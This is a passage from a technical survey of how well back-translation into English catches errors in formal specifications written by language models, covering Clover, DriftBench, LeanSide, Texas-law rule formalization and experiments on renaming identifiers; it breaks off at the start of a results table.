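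One way to separate the causes is to ask several competent people what the requirement means. If they disagree, the requirement needs to be clarified. If they agree on one meaning and the models agree on another, the models have made an error. The withdrawal example contains both problems. Nobody would say that 5 minus 7 is 0, so the truncation is a translation error. But people could well disagree about whether the bank should allow an overdraft, and the requirement doesn't specify this. A better model might avoid the truncation, but only the author can decide about overdrafts. A back-translation that adds "or zero if the withdrawal is larger" helps with both problems because it makes the author notice the case.

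Shared training doesn't explain every error that two models have in common. People get truncated subtraction wrong too, and contributors wrote the early statements in *Formal Conjectures* entirely by hand. The notation is itself misleading, because Lean writes truncated subtraction with an ordinary minus sign.

Researchers who study these errors can also miss them. Mohammad and Sheikh describe a formalization of "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective" that replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. (A homomorphism is a map that preserves the operation, a trivial kernel means that only the identity goes to the identity, and injective means that no two elements go to the same place.) This replacement makes the statement false. For example, the map that sends each pair (a, b) of natural numbers to a + b preserves addition and sends only (0, 0) to 0, but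 it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the replacement as a harmless change of convention because, they argue, the statement uses only the monoid structure.

### The errors that back-translation blurs

Wang and colleagues reviewed about 2,000 mismatched pairs of English and Lean statements and sorted the errors into 28 categories. They note that back-translation can hide an error by making the wrong statement seem consistent with its source, but they do not measure which categories this affects most. We can partly answer that question by examining what trace each kind of error leaves in the formal text.

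Wrong operators and objects are easy to spot in the back-translation. In one example, the formal statement of a theorem about the product of two functions uses addition instead of multiplication. The English should then have "sum" in place of "product", unless the back-translator recognises the theorem and recites it from memory.

If a specification is missing a premise, an accurate back-translation will be missing it too, so the comparer has to notice what is absent. GPT-4 often failed to do this in the Clover experiments. Extra premises are easier to spot. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a review of a widely used set of competition problems in Lean, found statements that omitted part of the problem and others with added assumptions that made the proof easier.

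A literal translation would reveal errors in quantifiers and logical connectives, but fluent English tends to hide them. Read literally, the faulty condition on the integers is clumsy and obviously wrong, whereas "distinct" is short and natural. The same is true of the swapped quantifiers in the extreme value theorem.

The worst cases are probably those where the formula looks right but a type, a bracket or a library convention is wrong. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* reports statements that cover only non-negative real numbers when the original problem covered all real numbers. The formula can be the same in both versions, and only a declaration differs, which a back-translator may shorten to "for every real number x". One statement in *Formal Conjectures* was meant to formalize the question of whether the upper limit of f(n)/n is infinite, but a misplaced bracket made Lean take the limit of the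 claims "f(n)/n is infinite", one for each n, instead of the limit of the numbers. Familiar names can also hide a library convention. Wang and colleagues describe truncation and bracket errors as preserving the intended meaning on paper while computing something different, and a back-translator is most likely to report the meaning on paper.

Mohammad and Sheikh planted errors in Lean statements by fixed rules and set each detection method to wrongly flag about 3% of the faithful statements. One method was a text comparison, and another asked a language model to judge the Lean statement directly against the English. The last column below gives a/r for the text comparison, which is the factor by which a pass would multiply the odds of faithfulness if all the errors were of the kind in that row.

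| Planted error | Caught by text comparison | Caught by direct judgement | Odds multiplier for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 66% | 74% | 2.9 |
| Hypotheses | 61% | 67% | 2.5 |
| Type conversions | 40% | 42% | 1.6 |

If a specification has a 0.7 prior chance of being faithful, a pass raises that to 0.87 when the only possible errors are in quantifiers, but only to 0.79 when they are in type conversions. The direct judge did hardly any better on type conversions, so most of the difficulty there seems to be in reading the Lean correctly rather than in describing it in English. Going through English hurts detection somewhat more for quantifiers. These errors were planted, and detection rates could well be worse for a model's own errors.

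Type errors are not rare either. Of the 291 statements that the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* fixed, 103 (35%) were wrong because someone missed a subtlety in how Lean represents types or operators. That share may overstate how common these errors are, because they often make a statement trivially true or false, and the automated provers are good at finding such statements.

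## How often has a round trip accepted a wrong specification?

Measured false-accept rates range from zero to above 90%. Much of that spread probably comes from how researchers set up their experiments. Some checks could use working code as well as the specification and the English. Some researchers planted the errors, while others studied mistakes the formalizer had made.

### Planted defects in Dafny programs

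The zero comes from Clover, which Sun and colleagues tested with GPT-4 in 2023. The model is now old, but they reported each check separately, so the results still show which parts of the system are effective.

Clover's test set contains one correct version and four defective versions of each of 60 textbook programs. The 240 defective versions were built to pass Dafny's verifier, so verification alone would have accepted them all. Clover's six checks together rejected every one, whether each check ran once or ten times with only one success needed.

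Two of the six checks compare the contract with the docstring, which serves as the requirement. In the back-translation check, GPT-4 describes the contract in English and then judges whether the description matches the docstring. In the rewriting check, GPT-4 writes a new contract from the docstring, and Dafny tries to prove the two contracts equivalent. The table shows how many of the 60 defective versions in each group these checks rejected with one run and with ten.

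| What the researchers changed | Back-translation check | Rewriting check | All six checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring only | 42, then 34 | 57, then 54 | 60, then 60 |
| Contract only, weakened | 24, then 13 | 60, then 60 | 60, then 60 |
| Contract and docstring, weakened together | 24, then 4 | 44, then 30 | 60, then 60 |
| Code and contract | 42, then 27 | 60, then 60 | 60, then 60 |

The second row is the closest to an ordinary text comparison, because the requirement is right and the contract is too weak. The back-translation check wrongly accepted 36 of the 60 weakened contracts (60%) with one run, and 78% with ten. The paper gives 60% as the rejection rate in one place, but its program-by-program results confirm 24 rejections, or 40%. The check accepted all 60 correct contracts either way, so a pass multiplies the odds that a contract is faithful by about 1.7 with one run and 1.3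 with ten.

The third row has only 4 rejections because Sun and colleagues weakened the contract and the docstring to match, so a check that compares only those two should accept them. The defect shows up only in comparison with the code, which they left unchanged and which still performed the full task. Suppose the contract and docstring of a sorting program require only ordered output, while the code also keeps every element. If GPT-4 describes the code, it will probably mention that the output contains the same elements as the input, which is missing from the weakened docstring. With ten runs, this comparison of code with docstring rejected 43 of the 60.

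The results for individual programs show that, with ten runs, 30 of the 60 jointly weakened versions passed both checks in the table and failed only those that use the program's code. Clover would have accepted these 30 without the checks that use the code. Another 12 failed only the checks in the table, and the remaining 18 failed checks of both kinds.

When a round trip uses only a specification, there is no code to compare it with. Even where code exists, it helps reveal the fault only if it does more than the faulty specification requires. A model that writes a program to satisfy its own weak contract may leave the same gap in the program and the contract.

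### Planted defects in Lean statements

DriftBench is Mohammad and Sheikh's benchmark of errors planted in Lean statements. When they set the text comparison to reject 3% of the faithful statements, it caught 58.9% of the faulty ones across all error types. Its false-accept rate was therefore about 41%, and a pass multiplies the odds that a specification is faithful by 2.4. If the prior probability of faithfulness is 0.7, a pass raises it to 0.85.

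This is better than the 60% for GPT-4's back-translation check, but the two comparers were not equally strict. GPT-4 rejected none of the correct contracts, and a comparer that never rejects correct contracts will usually accept more wrong ones.

Asking a language model to judge the Lean statement directly against the English caught slightly more, 63.3%. Mohammad and Sheikh propose a method that derives consequences from the English statement and uses automated proof to test whether the formal statement has the same ones. Its cheaper version caught 89.4% at about twice the cost of back-translation. The paper has some arithmetic errors (it reports 2,183 benchmark pairs, but the groups it lists add up to 2,132), so small differences between methods aren't very reliable.

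### Texas law

Amrollahi and colleagues ran the formal comparison on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules and studied the errors the models made, rather than planting errors themselves. In the main runs, one model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, did all the translation and repair.

In the paper, UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that the two formulas are equivalent, so the rule passes. SAT means that the solver found a disagreement or, in a few cases, reached no verdict.

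| Rules | Model | Passed at first | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 of 150 (45%) | 128 of 150 (85%) |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 92 of 150 (61%) | 124 of 150 (83%) |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 of 77 (62%) | 66 of 77 (86%) |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 51 of 76 (67%) | 60 of 76 (79%) |

In each of up to three repair rounds, the model looked at the rule, the two formulas and the English between them, named the first step that had lost meaning, and redid that step and everything after it. Pass rates, which measure agreement rather than accuracy, rose further for GPT-5.2 when Claude chose the step to redo.

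Amrollahi and colleagues counted a rule as drifted if their language-inference model classified the rule and its back-translation as unrelated or contradictory. The drift rates given earlier, 16.2% of passing results and 28.7% of failing ones, are from after repair. They pool 14 combinations of model, body of law and repair method, so nearly every rule appears seven times. The figures from before repair have less double counting and show a smaller gap: 39 of 258 passing results (15.1%) and 47 of 195 failing ones (24.1%) drifted.

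These counts give rough values for *a* and *r* if we treat drift as unfaithfulness. Before repair, 39 of the 86 drifted results passed, so *r* is about 0.45. Of the 367 others, 219 passed, so *a* is about 0.60. A pass then multiplies the odds of faithfulness by 1.3, which raises a prior of 0.7 to only about 0.75. After repair, *r* is 0.70, *a* is 0.83 and the multiplier is 1.2. Repair raised both pass rates and made a pass slightly weaker evidence of faithfulness.

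The true multiplier may be higher, because random mistakes in labelling drift would push the estimate towards 1. But the measure has more serious problems than random noise.

Drift compares the text of the rule with the text of the back-translation, so it misses any error that the back-translation hides. Those are the shared errors that a formal comparison is least able to find on its own.

Drift also leaves out two of the language-inference model's labels, which mark a back-translation as weaker or stronger than the rule. A dropped condition would often appear as one of these. Amrollahi and colleagues chose the "unrelated" and "contradictory" labels because only those clearly separated passing results from failing ones, so the reported gap is partly a product of the selection. The model labeled the back-translation weaker in 10.7% of passing results and 9.7% of failing ones, so the formal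 comparison seems to have given no warning of this kind of change. The "stronger" label was more common among passing results, which Amrollahi and colleagues attribute to wordy back-translations of correct formulas.

One of the researchers, trained in formal methods, also read 25 rules from the Claude runs alongside their first formalizations, without seeing the solver's verdict. For the 14 rules that passed, 13 formalizations were faithful and 1 had a minor fault, such as a wrong bound or a missing qualifier. For the 11 rules that failed, 8 formalizations were faithful and 3 had minor faults.

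That difference is in the right direction, but a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five if the verdict carried no information. The sample also contained no seriously wrong formalizations, so we cannot estimate from it how often the check accepts one. The sample is more informative about rejections. In 8 of the 11 failing cases the first formula was faithful, so the disagreement must have come from the back-translation or the second formalization.

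### Student proofs

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) counted how often the translation into Lean and the translation back into English were both wrong on the same input. The system checks proofs by students in an undergraduate linear algebra course. Language models turn each step of a proof into a Lean statement and then describe that statement in English, so students can see whether it matches what they meant. The back-translator receives the Lean code and any error messages, but not the student's text.

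Experts who knew the course reviewed 137 proofs from 23 study sessions. They found the system's version unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). The formalization alone was at fault in 36 of these 40 cases, the back-translation alone in 1, and both in 3.

The back-translator erred on 3 of the 39 steps that the formalizer got wrong, but on only 1 of the other 1,116. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, we would expect both to occur on about 0.1 steps, not 3. This is some of the most direct evidence that the errors are correlated, though it rests on very few cases and doesn't show why. A shared misconception could produce this pattern, but so could a vague step that leads to an awkward Lean statement that is harder to describe.

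In 36 of the same 39 cases, the back-translator described the wrong statement accurately, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. The back-translation could have hidden at most 3 errors (8%), which is fairly reassuring, although with a sample this small the underlying rate could be as high as about 20%.

The student still had to notice the mismatch. Students agreed with the experts on 87% of faithful steps and 83% of unfaithful ones, which gives a false-accept rate of about 17% and an odds multiplier of about 5. That is much better than the automated text comparisons above, but the task was easier because each student judged one short step and knew what they had meant by it. When students missed an unfaithful version, the system had usually marked the step as verified, and they were busy with the steps it had flagged.

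The rate for incorrect steps is high because the formalizer corrected some of the students' mistakes. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that the dimensions of two matrices no longer matched. Lean would not compile the step as written, so the formalizer kept revising it until it compiled. In the same way, a formalizer whose output has to compile may silently replace a flawed software requirement with a more sensible one.

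### Can planted defects stand in for a model's own mistakes?

Planted defects are not the formalizer's own mistakes, but they can still help reveal errors it shares with the back-translator. A back-translator that sees only the specification has no information about who wrote it. If it translates Lean's `1/3` as one third, it will mistranslate a planted `1/3` too. Researchers can therefore find its mistranslations by planting the right defects, as the low detection rate for type conversions in DriftBench suggests.

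What planted defects cannot reveal is how often the formalizer makes each error. For each type of error e, let w_e be its share of the formalizer's wrong specifications and let h_e be the chance that the check passes it. Then:

$$r = \sum_e w_e\,h_e$$

An experiment with planted defects can measure h_e, but the researcher sets the weights by choosing how many defects of each type to plant. Suppose a check passes 90% of truncated subtractions and 10% of wrong operators. A researcher who plants equal numbers of each will measure r = 0.5. The true r is 0.74 if truncated subtractions make up four-fifths of the formalizer's real errors, and 0.18 if they make up a tenth.

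Shared misconceptions should make the true figure higher than the one measured with planted errors, even though the planted errors are of the same broad types as most real ones. Mohammad and Sheikh found that their four types covered 94% of the errors that people identified in a sample of 400 outputs from a real formalizer. But within each type, the formalizer's own errors are in the particular cases it got wrong, and a related back-translator is most likely to miss the errors in those cases.

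Sun and colleagues expect the opposite bias. They required each defect to pass the verifier, which made the defects hard to reject, so they think acceptance rates would be lower for a more natural mix of errors. This is plausible for Clover as a whole, since many natural errors would fail verification. But that reasoning doesn't apply to wrong contracts that verify, which are the ones a round trip is supposed to catch.

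Tests with planted defects are most misleading for a check that formalizes the requirement a second time. Clover's rewriting check rejected all 60 weakened contracts, but GPT-4 had not written those contracts and had no particular tendency to omit the same clauses. GPT-4 would probably repeat its own omissions in the second contract, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the check would handle them.

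Another experiment tested Clover on GPT-4's own work. GPT-4 wrote code and a contract from each of the 60 docstrings 20 times, and 652 of the 1,200 answers were incorrect. Clover accepted none of the incorrect answers and 490 of the 548 correct ones. This is encouraging, but the 652 include programs that did not compile or that Dafny could not verify, which can be rejected without a round trip. The paper does not report the answers with a wrong contract separately, so we can't calculate a false-accept rate for them.

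The system also did well on natural errors made by people. Sun and colleagues ran it on 33 Dafny programs from a collection that other researchers had translated by hand from Python. Clover accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected 9, of which 6 were wrong. One of the 6 is a function that tests whether n is a perfect square. Its contract should guarantee that if the answer is "false", no integer squared equals n. But it guarantees this only for squares strictly between 0 and n, which could never equal n, so the guarantee is empty. With only 6 wrong programs, however, the result is consistent with a false-accept rate as high as 39%, and GPT-4 may not share the errors that people make.

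The worst figure for a model's own errors comes from the Herald evaluation. The pipeline accepted 97% of the translations, but Yousefzadeh and Cao found only 67% correct. Out of every 100 translations, 33 were wrong and the pipeline rejected only 3, so it accepted at least 30 wrong ones. That makes r at least 0.91, more than twice the rate for planted errors in DriftBench. The two experiments used different models and comparers, so the origin of the errors may explain only part of the gap.

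A fair test would run the same check on both kinds of error. Mohammad and Sheikh could use a separate set of 384 pairs in DriftBench, for which a language model wrote the Lean statements and two experts judged them. They report how closely a direct judge and their own method agreed with the experts on this set, but give no result for back-translation.

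## What if the back-translator copies names or wording?

A formalizer tends to take its names from the requirement. If the task is to sort a list, it will probably name the function `sort` and the ordering condition `is_sorted`. The verifier treats these names as arbitrary labels, but a language model can repeat them as English without reading the formulas they refer to. Descriptive names therefore reveal part of the requirement to the back-translator even when its prompt omits the requirement.

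### A predicate that checks only two elements

Here is a Dafny contract for the requirement "sort the list". A predicate is a named condition, and `seq<int>` is a sequence of whole numbers whose positions start at 0.

```
predicate is_sorted(s: seq<int>) {
  |s| >= 2 ==> s[0] <= s[1]
}

method sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures is_sorted(b)
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

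The last line requires the output to have the same elements as the input, a condition the earlier sorting contract lacked. This time the fault is in the definition of `is_sorted`. For a sequence of two or more elements, it requires only that the first be no larger than the second. For the input 3, 1, 2, the output 1, 3, 2 therefore satisfies the contract.

A back-translator that relies on the names might write "returns the elements of the input in sorted order", which matches the requirement. Now replace `is_sorted` with `p1` and `sort` with `m1`:

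```
predicate p1(s: seq<int>) {
  |s| >= 2 ==> s[0] <= s[1]
}

method m1(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures p1(b)
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

This version allows exactly the same outputs, but the back-translator has to read the definition to describe it. It might write "returns the same elements as the input, with the first no larger than the second if there are at least two". A comparer can now see the fault. Renaming the predicate alone might not have been enough, because the method name `sort` gives the same hint.

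A careful model could also describe the first version correctly if it can see the definition. If the prompt leaves the definition out, the back-translator has only the name to work from. With neutral names, it could only write "the output satisfies p1", and a reader could at least see that something is missing.

In a formal comparison, the copied name can expose the fault, because a second formalizer that writes its own definition of "sorted" will probably get it right. But if both formalizers must use the same file of definitions, the second will probably call `is_sorted` again. The two contracts are then identical, including the faulty definition, so the check passes.

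Repeating the check is unlikely to help, and switching to another developer's model may not help much either, because the same name is in the input each time.

Renaming helps only with errors that a name hides. The withdrawal contract from earlier would become "returns x minus y", which still doesn't show the truncation. Renaming also can't help with a misread `1/3`, because there is no name to replace.

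### Signs of copying in round-trip systems

When Sun and colleagues built Clover, they noticed that GPT-4 could sometimes write the correct code from an incomplete docstring or contract, and that a descriptive function signature could be "quite revealing" by itself. They worried that GPT-4 was recalling similar programs from its training data, so they used generic function names such as `foo`.

Clover's results suggest that the function name was only one of several hints. In one of its checks, GPT-4 writes code from a contract with a neutral function name, and the check compares the new code with the original on five test inputs. With correct contracts, the new code matched in 88% of cases. With deliberately weakened contracts, it still matched in 34 of 60 cases (57%), although those contracts no longer required everything the original code did. GPT-4 had apparently inferred the usual task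 from the parameters and the remaining clauses. A back-translator could do the same, so neutral names make copying harder but don't prevent the model from recognizing the task.

In the Texas experiments, Amrollahi and colleagues gave the model the same vocabulary of nearly 200 predicates in every prompt. The back-translations tended to repeat these names, so the second formalizer could often choose the same predicate as the first by matching words. Suppose a rule concerns vehicles on the shoulder of a road and the first formalizer wrongly chooses `on_roadway`. The back-translator writes "on the roadway", the second formalizer chooses `on_roadway` again, and the formal comparison passes. Comparing the back-translation with the original text is more likely to catch the error, because "shoulder" and "roadway" are different words.

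Two of their findings fit this account. The language-inference model gave its "stronger" label, which copied names made more likely, to 21.7% of passing results and 15.5% of failing ones, as we would expect if copied names help the second formula match the first. Among the 26 rules that no repair method could fix, one recurring cause was that the vocabulary had no suitable predicate, so the two formalizers chose different substitutes. Neither finding shows that any wrong specification passed because of a name.

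Copied wording can also affect the comparer. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that language-inference models have a known lexical-overlap bias, which means they tend to conclude that one text implies another when the two share many words. A back-translation that repeats the requirement's phrases could therefore be judged a match even if it leaves out a condition.

Names can also distort an experiment that measures how well a check works. In early runs of claimcheck, Amster and colleagues included each benchmark row's name in the prompt, and the name could reveal how they had built the row. A model might then tell a faithful specification from a damaged one without reading either, so they removed the names.

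A descriptive name does not always mislead the back-translator, as one of their examples shows. The requirement was to remove the front element of an array, and the method kept the name `remove_front`, but the contract specified removing the last element. The back-translator, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly wrote that the result contained all elements except the last. It probably helped that the faulty condition was a single, easily visible line.

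Clover's test set does not include the harder case, a name like `is_sorted` whose definition is elsewhere. According to Amster and colleagues, who built their Dafny benchmark from that set, none of its programs defines a helper function or predicate. Clover's acceptance rates on them therefore don't show whether it would catch a faulty definition hidden behind a name. But 15 of the 50 Dafny programs in the hand-translated collection that Sun and colleagues also tried needed such helpers, which put them out of scope.

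### Renaming experiments on code

Three groups of experiments change the names in a program but not its behaviour. They all use program code, so applying their results to specifications is an inference.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four models to summarize Python code before and after renaming. Some of the code was classes with descriptive names, and the rest came from programming competitions. GPT-4o scored each summary from 0 to 100 against a reference.

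| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, renamed | Competition code, original names | Competition code, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The average drop was about 19 points for classes and 3 for competition code. Variable names carry less information in competition programs, where they are typically about two characters long, compared with eight in the classes. Competition programs also tend to use standard algorithms, which a model can recognise from the structure alone.

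In one example, GPT-4o correctly identified a class as the game Minesweeper when it had names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `sweep`. After those names were changed, it described the grid updates line by line and never mentioned the game. The second description is a poor summary but might be a better back-translation, because the comparer needs to know what the formal text requires, not what its author probably intended. The scoring rewarded summaries that captured the intent, so some of the lost points may reflect more literal descriptions rather than less accurate ones.

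Predicting a program's output is a better test of accurate reading, since names don't affect the answer. Le and colleagues gave functions misleading names, such as `compute_max` for one that adds numbers, and asked the models to work through the code step by step. First-attempt accuracy fell by 0.3 to 8.9 points, depending on the model and the type of code. The models could therefore follow misnamed code fairly well when the task required them to trace it, which a request for a short description doesn't.

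Names can also prompt a model to recall an answer it has memorised. Le and colleagues changed the inputs to programs so that the correct outputs changed too, then counted how often a model still gave the old answer from the dataset. On competition code, GPT-4o gave the old answer 13 times with the original names and twice with misleading ones. A back-translator that recognises the name of a famous theorem could similarly recall the textbook statement and miss an error in the formal one.

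Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong names make a model more likely to choose a wrong description. In their framework, Face/Off, they gave a function the names from an unrelated function, showed the model descriptions of both, and asked which description fitted the code. The table shows how often the model chose correctly.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Names from the other function |
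|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 76% |

The last three models did as well with neutral names as with the original ones, so they could clearly read the code. But when the code used the other function's names, they chose the wrong description between 21% and 27% of the time. The faulty `is_sorted` has the same conflict between name and code, which is probably harder to notice because a condition on the first two elements is much closer to "sorted" than one random function is to another.

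Shen and colleagues tried warning the models by showing them examples of renamed code and telling them to replace the names with neutral ones before answering. These prompts improved several code-summary scores, but none closed the gap between code with its original names and code with misleading ones. In a separate test that changed one name at a time, function names affected the summaries more than parameter or local variable names did, even though a function's name appeared only about once in each sample.

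Names mattered much less for a narrow question. Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify the types of 317 variables, chosen because the nearby code made each type (a number or a list, for example) clear. Renaming the variables changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 points. Asking a back-translator which elements a predicate compares may therefore be safer than asking for a one-sentence description of the whole contract.

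In the third set of experiments, from *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. He planted wrong names in a physics simulation, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart. He then scrambled the code with a standard tool and asked the model to make it readable again. The model kept the wrong name in all 12 runs across four prompts, three of which told it to check the names. When the prompt asked for a fresh implementation, the model kept `attraction` in only 1 of 5 runs. In a pathfinding program, it kept the wrong names in all 5 ordinary runs and in none of the 5 fresh implementations.

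This is only weak evidence that a back-translator would write misleading English. In 15 of 17 runs on the simulation, the comments beside the wrong names described the operations correctly, and the model fixed wrong names when the code was already readable. The study covers only two programs, and its author knew which names were wrong when scoring the comments. Still, it shows that a model can describe an operation correctly while using a wrong name in the same answer, and that an instruction to check names may have no effect.

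Applying these results on code to specifications could overstate or understate the problem. Contracts and theorem statements are usually short, and names seem to matter less when the relevant logic is nearby, as it was in the `remove_front` contract. But a specification can consist almost entirely of named predicates defined in another file, which gives the names more influence than in ordinary code. Most of the models in these experiments are also much weaker than current ones, which may read definitions more carefully.

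### Copied words in machine translation

Machine translation had the same problem two decades ago. Researchers translated a sentence into another language and back, then measured how well the result matched the original, usually with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share. Moon, Cho and Park (2020) recount in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* that this practice was common until Somers (2005) and others argued against it because the round-trip scores were a poor guide to the quality of the first translation.

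Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-trip Translation for Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation*, trace the poor results mainly to copying in statistical translation systems, which neural networks later replaced. Suppose an English–German system does not know the word "gearbox" and leaves it in the German sentence. The reverse system leaves it unchanged too, so the original English comes back perfectly even though neither system translated the word. When Zhuo and colleagues removed the copying, the round-trip scores did reflect the quality of the first translation.

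The name `is_sorted` can pass through a specification unchanged, just as "gearbox" passes through the German sentence. A German reader would notice the English word, but English names are normal in formal text, so `is_sorted` doesn't look wrong.

Moon and colleagues describe how a round trip can also hide an error without copying. If the first system shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", the second may restore the full name because it is so familiar. They suggest this is one reason why back-translators trained on a standard set of news articles were slightly worse than commercial systems at separating good systems from bad ones. A back-translator that turns an incomplete ordering condition into "sorts the list" hides an error in much the same way.

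They also found that BLEU caused part of the old problem, because it penalizes a good paraphrase for using different words. They compared 22 English–German systems, using Google's translator to translate back. The correlation between round-trip scores and human ratings was 0.80 with BLEU and 0.95 with a measure based on meaning. For English to Chinese, however, the meaning-based correlation was only 0.07.

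Even the high correlations offer limited reassurance about specifications. They show that a round trip can rank whole translation systems by average quality over many sentences, but a specification check has to decide whether one particular translation is right.

### Neutral names and their cost

The most direct remedy is to replace descriptive names before back-translation. An ordinary program should do the renaming, since a language model might change something else. Shen and colleagues checked that their renamed code had the same syntax tree as the original, apart from the names. For a specification, the renaming should cover functions, predicates, parameters, theorems and hypotheses.

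The new names should be easy to tell apart. When Le and colleagues used strings of nearly identical characters as names, DeepSeek V3's accuracy at predicting the output of classes fell from 90.0% to 69.3%. With simple placeholders such as `var1` and `var2`, it was 85.5%.

Comments need to be removed too, because they often repeat the requirement. For their Lean, Isabelle and Rocq tests, Amster and colleagues used PutnamBench, a collection of competition problems. Each problem's English statement appears directly above its formal version, so they separated the two. They also removed the body of each Dafny method, since a model could infer the intent from the implementation.

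Once `is_sorted` has been renamed `p1`, the back-translator needs its definition. PutnamBench stores the answer to a problem as a separate named constant, and Amster and colleagues substituted the answer back into the statement so that the model could see the full claim. With predicates, it is harder to know when to stop expanding definitions. The definition of `p1` uses only basic operations, but a theorem about compact sets relies on a library definition that relies on others. Expanding them all would produce a long formula that a model could easily misread, and it would remove the word "compact", which a mathematician would look for.

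Some names have to stay. The Texas wildlife vocabulary includes a predicate, `protected_by_code`, for animals that the law protects. It has no definition, so the solver treats it as an arbitrary property of animals, and only its name connects it to the law. If it were renamed `p7`, a back-translator could write only "the animal has property p7". Liu and colleagues include method signatures and documentation in their clause-by-clause comparison because an assertion about a method is hard to interpret without them.

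A reasonable compromise is to rename whatever the formalizer defined itself and keep names from an established library or a fixed vocabulary that people have reviewed. The back-translator could still misread library names that mean something slightly different from what they suggest, such as Lean's minus sign for natural numbers. A short note on the library's conventions in the back-translator's prompt might help.

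Neutral names can also make a check reject faithful specifications more often. Shen and colleagues measured a similar effect by asking models whether a single description fitted a piece of code. With neutral names, the share of correct descriptions that GPT-4o-mini accepted fell from 77% to 59%. It fell from 88% to 75% for Llama 3 70B and from 81% to 71% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

In a round trip, the odds multiplier a/r determines how informative a pass is. If renaming lowered *a* by as much as it did for GPT-4o-mini, it would make a pass more informative only if it also cut r by more than 22%, for example from 0.50 to below 0.39. We can't tell from the experiment whether it would, because the incorrect descriptions belonged to randomly chosen functions and the models rejected nearly all of them with both original and neutral names.

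Another option is to run the back-translation twice, once with the original names and once with neutral ones, and compare the two texts. For the faulty contract, the version with the original names might read "in sorted order" and the neutral one "with the first no larger than the second". A reviewer can then check where the texts disagree, and can still read the version with names. This requires an extra back-translation and a comparison, and some disagreements will be false alarms caused by the neutral version's clumsier wording.

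Misleading names can test the back-translator. If a correct definition of `is_sorted` is renamed `has_no_duplicates` and the back-translation mentions duplicates, the model followed the name instead of the formula. Doing this with many specifications gives a rough measure of how much the back-translator relies on names. The test would be worth repeating after any training that rewards agreement, since that training could encourage copying.

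But a name that is completely wrong may be easier to catch than one that is nearly right. A more realistic test would plant small faults in the definitions, then run the check once with the original names and once with neutral ones. Suppose that 40 of 100 faulty specifications pass with their original names and 15 pass with neutral ones, while the acceptance rate for faithful specifications falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The multiplier a/r then rises from 2.4 to 5.7. With a prior of 0.7, the chance that an accepted specification is faithful rises from 0.85 to 0.93, so renaming would be worth the extra rejections of faithful specifications.

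## Does it help to hide the requirement from the back-translator?

A back-translator can get the whole requirement from a prompt that includes it, or part of it from a descriptive name. A model that has just read "sort the list" may well describe a contract as sorting when it only requires the output to be in order, so many round-trip systems show the back-translator only the specification.

There is good evidence that hiding the requirement from the back-translator works better than showing it. It is much less clear that a blind round trip beats a direct judge, which is a single model call that checks the specification against the requirement.

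### The two calls in claimcheck

Amster and colleagues built claimcheck to read a specification and judge it in separate model calls. In the first call, the back-translator receives the specification and any definitions needed to read it, and describes in plain English what the specification guarantees. In the second, the comparer receives that description and the requirement, but not the specification. It returns a verdict and names any discrepancy.

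One of Amster and colleagues' test cases has the requirement "Swap two integers", but its contract applies only when the first integer is 0. A back-translator given the requirement could easily write "swaps two integers". Without the requirement, nothing in particular would lead it to drop the odd condition. They argue that a direct judge has the same weakness, because the requirement biases it toward finding a match, and that instructing it to ignore this bias may not work.

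In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the back-translations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared them with the requirements. Haiku's prompt included an instruction to leave out structure that carries no meaning, such as a double negation. Sonnet's prompt listed harmless rewrites and the kinds of mismatch to look for.

### A benchmark with harmless edits

The benchmark has 3,234 rows, each pairing a requirement with a specification and a label for whether they match. Of these, 362 are Dafny contracts from Clover's test set. The rest are theorem statements for competition problems from PutnamBench, with 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq, another proof assistant.

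The unfaithful Dafny rows use Clover's planted defects. A program created the unfaithful theorem statements by applying fixed rules, such as negating the whole statement or replacing "for all" with "there exists". In Lean, it also changed numbers and made inequalities stricter or looser.

If every unfaithful row had an edit and every faithful row were untouched, a judge could score well by spotting edits without understanding either text. Amster and colleagues therefore added 1,029 faithful rows, about a third of the benchmark, in which they rewrote the specification without changing its meaning. For example, one rewrite joins two Dafny postconditions with "and". For Dafny and Lean, a prover confirmed that each rewrite was equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the rewrites follow general laws of logic, such as the rule that "not not P" means P.

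The main measure is macro recall, the average of the share of faithful rows that a method accepts and the share of unfaithful rows that it rejects. In terms of the acceptance rate a and the false-accept rate r:

$$\text{macro recall} = \frac{a + (1-r)}{2}$$

A method that accepts everything scores 50%, however many of the rows are faithful.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
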